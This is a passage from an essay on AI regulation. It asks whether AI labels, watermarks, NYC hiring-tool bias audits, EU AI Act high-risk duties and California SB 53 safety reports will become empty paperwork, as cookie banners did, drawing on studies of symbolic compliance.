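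Yet about 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. Cookie banners usually fail earlier, because people never take in what they are agreeing to. In the experiment, people took in the label and judged the argument much as they would have without it, which is reasonable if the argument is sound. Whether the label failed depends on its purpose. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see. The labels in the experiment satisfied that right. The Commission also hopes that transparency will reduce manipulation, and for that purpose the result is discouraging.

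Labels seem to matter more for news headlines, which give readers no argument to assess. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether humans or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

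Both experiments measured reactions soon after people saw a label, so they provide little evidence about fatigue. The newsletter article *A label does not change behavior* mentions a 2026 study in which AI labels had significantly less influence on sharing after eighteen days. The critics predict this kind of decline, but a second-hand mention of one study is weak evidence for it.

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments, with several thousand participants in all, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in professors, designers, investment funds and others. Students' trust in a professor fell by about 16 per cent when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Trust fell whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary, but it fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. A company that doesn't expect to be exposed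 therefore has a reason to make its notice inconspicuous.

### How far the comparison holds

The two kinds of notice differ most in what they permit. People who click "accept" to get rid of a cookie banner give up a protection, because the click allows tracking that would otherwise be unlawful. An AI notice requires no click and permits nothing, so people who ignore it are in roughly the position they would have been in without it. The guidelines stress that a company can comply with Article 50 and still break the law. For example, an employer who puts up a sign about emotion recognition in the office generally remains in breach of the Act's ban on using it there.

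The duty closest to the cookie rule concerns emotion recognition where it is lawful. The deployer must tell people that the system is operating, but Article 50 does not require the deployer to state the purpose or let anyone refuse. People who object have to rely on data protection law.

AI notices may also be rarer than the critics assume. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, notes that the rules leave out the vast majority of AI-assisted work. But platforms add their own labels, and AI content is spreading. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* warns that labels could become uninformative if most online content comes from AI. It also argues that Article 50 probably requires marks on what AI agents do online, partly because people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for human opinion. The Commission's guidelines instead exempt web requests and browser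 actions that people are not meant to perceive, which limits the number of marks but leaves some of this activity unmarked.

Critics blame four features for the failure of cookie banners, and the one AI notices most easily avoid is the unusable notice. "You are talking to an AI system" is far quicker to read than a cookie banner's descriptions of outside companies, though it is short partly because it covers so little. Raphael Fischer, a researcher at the Technical University of Dortmund, told Rudl (2026), in *Trügerische Transparenz*, that a label can show whether someone used AI, but not whether the result is correct, fair or reliable. A patient reading AI-written health advice needs to know whether it meets those standards more than whether AI wrote it.

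Companies control the design of AI notices and labels, as they do with cookie banners. The EU has published icons for AI content but does not require anyone to use them, and Fischer fears that users will have to learn different symbols on each platform. Irfan notes that YouTube often puts its disclosure of altered videos in the expanded description, which many viewers never open. Article 50 requires clear and distinguishable information, and under the guidelines a notice that people can easily overlook does not meet that requirement. The authorities could enforce this much as the French regulator enforced the reject button, but after four months it is too early to tell whether they will.

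They could also check only whether a label exists. Irfan would have independent testers measure how many ordinary people can explain what a label means, and would reject any label that fails. Article 50 contains no such test.

The AI Act combines its notices with bans and stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties while letting most of the notice duties start on time. This lends some support to the charge that notices displace stronger rules, but it does not show that the notices caused the delay.

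### Marks that software reads

Machine-readable marks don't cause fatigue because people don't need to see them. A provider can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in a text or image, or attach a record of origin to the file. It must also give people a way to check for the mark. Under the guidelines, marks should work accurately, survive common alterations and deliberate attacks, and be detectable across companies' systems, as far as technically feasible. An outsider can measure all of this, so the marking duty is closer to a substantive rule than the chatbot notice is.

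A mark on AI-generated content is useless if nobody looks for it, just as the browser signal Do Not Track was useless when advertisers ignored it. The AI Act requires providers to add these marks, but it only encourages social networks to preserve them and help users detect them.

Marks are also easy to lose. Kovalchuk (2026) reports in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that Anthropic now embeds an invisible watermark in text from Claude models released after 2 August, and warns that text without one may still come from AI. Kovalchuk writes that taking a screenshot or re-saving a file can break the record of where content came from, and that the Act can do almost nothing in practice about a malicious person who runs a modified, freely downloadable model on their own machines.

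People may still take a missing label as a sign that content is genuine. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried fact-check warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Irfan expects AI labels to mislead people in the same way. Much AI content could go unlabelled, since Article 50 exempts private individuals who post deepfakes on social media for purely personal reasons, as well as AI-written articles that an editor has properly reviewed.

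The cookie comparison leaves out this danger because it concerns labels that people ignore. Labels can lend credibility to unlabelled fakes only if people have learned to rely on them. Irfan therefore wants regulators to measure false reassurance as well as comprehension, and to repeat the tests whenever a platform redesigns its feed.

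## Audits, assessments and safety reports by AI companies

Many AI rules require companies to assess risks, keep records, commission audits or publish safety reports. Users don't have to click through these documents, so consent fatigue cannot undermine the rules. Critics expect them to fail differently, with companies producing the paperwork, authorities and courts accepting it as proof of compliance, and the AI systems staying the same.

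### How paperwork comes to count as proof

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described this failure in *Working Law* (2016), a study of employment discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate but does not define discrimination. Edelman argued that so much inequality at work remained fifty years later partly because of symbolic compliance, meaning visible steps that show obedience to a rule without advancing its purpose. An employer can adopt an equality policy and never enforce it, or hire a diversity officer and give the office no power.

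Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, describes Edelman's account of how such steps acquire legal weight. When a law is vague, personnel managers and company lawyers decide what it means in practice, and they define their task as avoiding lawsuits. They write policies, set up complaint procedures and keep records. An employee who suffers discrimination then takes the complaint to people who work for the accused company. If she sues anyway, the company uses its procedure as a defence. Judges at first only mention such procedures. Later they treat them as evidence that the company did not discriminate, and eventually some accept their existence as sufficient.

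In 1986 the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that having a grievance procedure is enough to protect an employer, and the defence it created in 1998 requires employers to take reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. Edelman criticises what courts have accepted as reasonable care.

*Let's Talk* (2019), a review that applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of the outcome, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. AI rules often meet all three conditions.

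Waldman, an American law professor, found the same process in privacy law. Eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals he interviewed agreed with an executive who said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". The GDPR requires companies to carry out an impact assessment before they handle personal data in ways that carry a high risk. If a company's product later misuses data, the company can present the assessment as proof of care, and Waldman fears that this discourages users and regulators from pursuing the case. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common the attitude is, and companies that protect privacy well also need records. Waldman grants that many privacy professionals are sincere, and he regards the process as incomplete and reversible.

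In *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, defends a system that gives companies much of this work. She distinguishes three reasons to regulate decisions made by algorithms: they may be wrong or biased, treat people as objects, or rest on reasons that nobody could justify. For error and bias, she favours having companies examine their own systems under a regulator's supervision. But a report showing that a lending system is accurate on average does not help an applicant who was refused a loan for a bad reason. That person needs individual rights, such as a right to contest the decision.

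Kaminski's defence depends on outsiders being able to see what companies do. She writes that an impact assessment should be a conversation between the company, the regulator and third parties such as the people affected. Under the GDPR, it stays largely inside the company. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2021) calls it "a form of monitored self-regulation" and points out that the GDPR does not require companies to publish it. Journalists and campaign groups could partly make up for this secrecy by combining what many people learn about their own cases by using their individual rights, though Kaminski expects that to be slow and expensive.

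Kaminski and Waldman disagree about vague law. Kaminski expects regulators' guidance to clarify the GDPR's open terms over time. Waldman replies that companies interpret the terms first, and their practices become established before a court has ruled. Waldman's later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, challenges the whole combination of individual rights and internal compliance, which most recent American privacy bills share. The history of cookies gives each of them some support. Companies treated continued browsing as consent for years, as Waldman would predict, but regulators and the Court of Justice eventually settled the question.

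### New York City's bias audits

The best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City, whose Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

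For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

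The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law, because the law largely lets them decide whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is disobeying the law, is exempt, or uses no such tool.

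The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. This can be rational, especially for employers with the worst results, because fines for breaking Local Law 144 could total at most about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could serve as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

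Enforcement did little to change this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. It had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

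Three of the four features that critics blame for the cookie banner's failure are present in New York. Job seekers cannot use the disclosures. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without finding any, and none of the audit reports explained enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply. The employer controls the procedure and gains when it fails. The city checked only documents, and did so badly. The fourth feature, displacement of a stronger rule, is less evident because federal discrimination law still applies and the audits could supply evidence for claims under it.

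### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act uses the same kind of system for much larger aims. It classes AI used in hiring, education, credit and several other fields as high-risk. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay on the European economic policy blog Silicon Continent, lists the main duties: a risk management system, good data governance, automatic logs, information for those who deploy the AI, and effective human oversight.

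For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own product. It compiles technical documentation, checks the system against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which is also used on consumer goods such as toys. Outside bodies are more involved in assessing some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices, which often already needed independent checks.

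Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and technical standards as its "softer belly". The Act leaves much of the detail to standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations, and a provider that follows the official standards is presumed to have met the corresponding duties. A committee of specialists therefore largely decides what counts as the "appropriate" level of accuracy the Act requires. Kaminski and Selbst see this as a threat to both the substance and the legitimacy of the rules.

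They also object that the Act treats AI as a product, like a machine that a manufacturer can make safe before selling it, even though AI systems often replace official processes for making decisions about people. A person wronged by an official can normally appeal. The AI Act gives individuals no right of redress, although they can complain to an authority and, for some decisions, ask for an explanation. Kaminski's earlier defence of self-regulation depended on pairing it with individual rights, so by her own standard the Act lacks an essential part. The GDPR partly fills this gap when a system handles personal data.

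Some of the Act's defenders address a criticism other than empty procedure. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act does not stifle innovation and can serve as a base for responsible AI. The Act's own text is a better reply to the charge of empty procedure, because several duties concern the system itself and not only its paperwork: training data must be sufficiently representative, a person must be able to override the system, and the remaining risks must be acceptable. Authorities can demand the documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. They can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and can impose fines. Inspectors can compare a company's records with how its system behaves, which gives the records a use they lack in a cookie banner.

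The Act also closes one of New York's loopholes, at least for hiring. A provider may conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow clerical task, but must document that conclusion. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so software that scores job candidates by their personal traits will normally be covered regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the score.

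Nobody can yet test whether the defence holds in practice. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had argued that companies could not prepare while the technical standards were unfinished. The delay illustrates the weakness Kaminski and Selbst identified, because legislators had passed binding duties whose practical content depended on committees that had not finished their work.

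Of the cookie banner's four faults, company control over the procedure appears most clearly in the AI Act's high-risk rules. Unreadable notices are a smaller danger, since most of the documents go to authorities and professional users. Whether authorities will look beyond the documents is unknown. The Act also bans some practices outright, and political pressure so far has been to weaken the procedures. These facts give little support to the idea that the procedures satisfied everyone and kept stronger rules away.

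### Safety reports by frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The largest must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

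Few members of the public will read a safety framework, and the law does not depend on them to. The intended readers are officials, researchers and journalists, who have the time and training to compare different companies' frameworks and notice when a promised test is missing. An incident report is also harder to turn into a formality than a routine assessment, because it concerns a particular event that a whistleblower or victim may reveal anyway.

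Developers still write the safety frameworks they are judged against. Under SB 53, a company chooses its own tests and decides how much risk would make it hold back a model. If the company breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. This penalty is a real constraint, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little and keep their frameworks vague, because vague frameworks are easy to obey.

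SB 53 and the AI Act use computing thresholds, which leave companies less room to dispute whether they are covered than New York's test of how much weight a recruiter gives a score. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. But outsiders can only estimate how much computing power went into a model, and a dangerous model could fall below the thresholds if its developer trained it efficiently.

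Europe has gone further in letting the authorities check effects. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to the same maximum as for breaches of the notice duties. If a provider reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, the Commission can request access to the model and test that claim.

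Symbolic compliance could enter through the code of practice for these models, which the AI Office helped industry and other experts to draw up. Like the code on AI labels, it is voluntary but helps those who follow it to demonstrate compliance. This is convenient for everyone, but becomes dangerous if officials begin to treat a complete set of documents as showing that the model is safe. Silicon Continent criticises the many non-binding guidelines, codes and templates for adding ambiguity, which on Edelman's account is where symbolic compliance begins.

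Like cookie banners, frontier AI safety reporting relies on a procedure that the regulated company designs, but it largely avoids the problem of a notice nobody can use. California's law makes it easier to check whether a company follows its own document than whether the document is any good, while the European Commission has the power to check both. Safety reports might persuade legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary, or they might equally supply the evidence for adopting them. The laws are too recent to tell.

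### Fewer rules, firmer limits or outside tests

People who agree that a procedure achieves little can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Silicon Continent, writing before the delay, wants Europe to have fewer rules. It cites an American entrepreneur whose software adapts lessons to each pupil and who would not enter the European market on the grounds that such a model would soon be illegal there. That is an exaggeration, because the Act bans inferring pupils' emotions in schools but allows adaptive teaching that meets the high-risk duties. The cost of meeting those duties is a fairer complaint. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for the high-risk stage to be suspended until its drawbacks were better understood. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, now thinks closing specific gaps in existing law would have been better.

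These critics mainly object that the rules burden companies, which is a separate complaint from saying that companies can satisfy them with empty gestures. A rule can have both faults, and a duty that costs money and changes nothing deserves repeal. But existing law often cannot work without the information that procedures produce. The American agency that enforces federal discrimination law usually depends on complaints, and job candidates seldom know that the software that rejected them rejects women more often than men. Draghi himself wanted authorities to judge models by their actual capabilities and demonstrated risks, which requires somebody to test the capabilities and record the harms first.

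Others want substantive limits. *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024) endorses the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's argument that privacy law's emphasis on individual control and procedural compliance misses the real nature of privacy harm. Applied to New York, this approach would forbid hiring tools with an impact ratio below a set level, instead of requiring employers to publish the ratio, whatever it is.

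Edelman's own example is the best argument against relying on limits alone. Title VII is a substantive rule that bans discrimination outright, yet employers still answered it with policies and training because nobody had defined a clear test of success. A precise numerical limit would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but easier to game. Wright and colleagues point out that measurements become less reliable once decisions depend on them, and that researchers have caught both polluting companies and their auditors reporting false air-quality data. A tool could also meet a limit for race and sex while rejecting disabled applicants, whom New York's audits do not cover.

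A third group would keep the procedures and have outsiders test the results. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a report by the American research institute Data & Society, considers impact assessments promising because they can connect a harm to whoever must remedy it, but warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* shows that companies' own statements are a poor guide. It examined more than 2,500 apps in Spain after the Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending data to the United States, and found discrepancies between the apps' privacy policies and where their data actually went.

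Testing an AI system from outside is harder than checking a website's cookies, which any browser can record. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's system. An auditor who depends on the client for the next contract also has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor and require the vendor to open its system, but it would need competent staff. Silicon Continent reports that even the EU's central AI offices have struggled to find them.

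Outside testing seems the most useful of the three remedies, because without it no one can trust a company's report or be sure that the company is obeying a limit. But there must also be a limit to enforce. A better-run department in New York could have found all 17 problems in the published audits, but Local Law 144 would still have allowed an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.7, as long as it posted the figure on its website.
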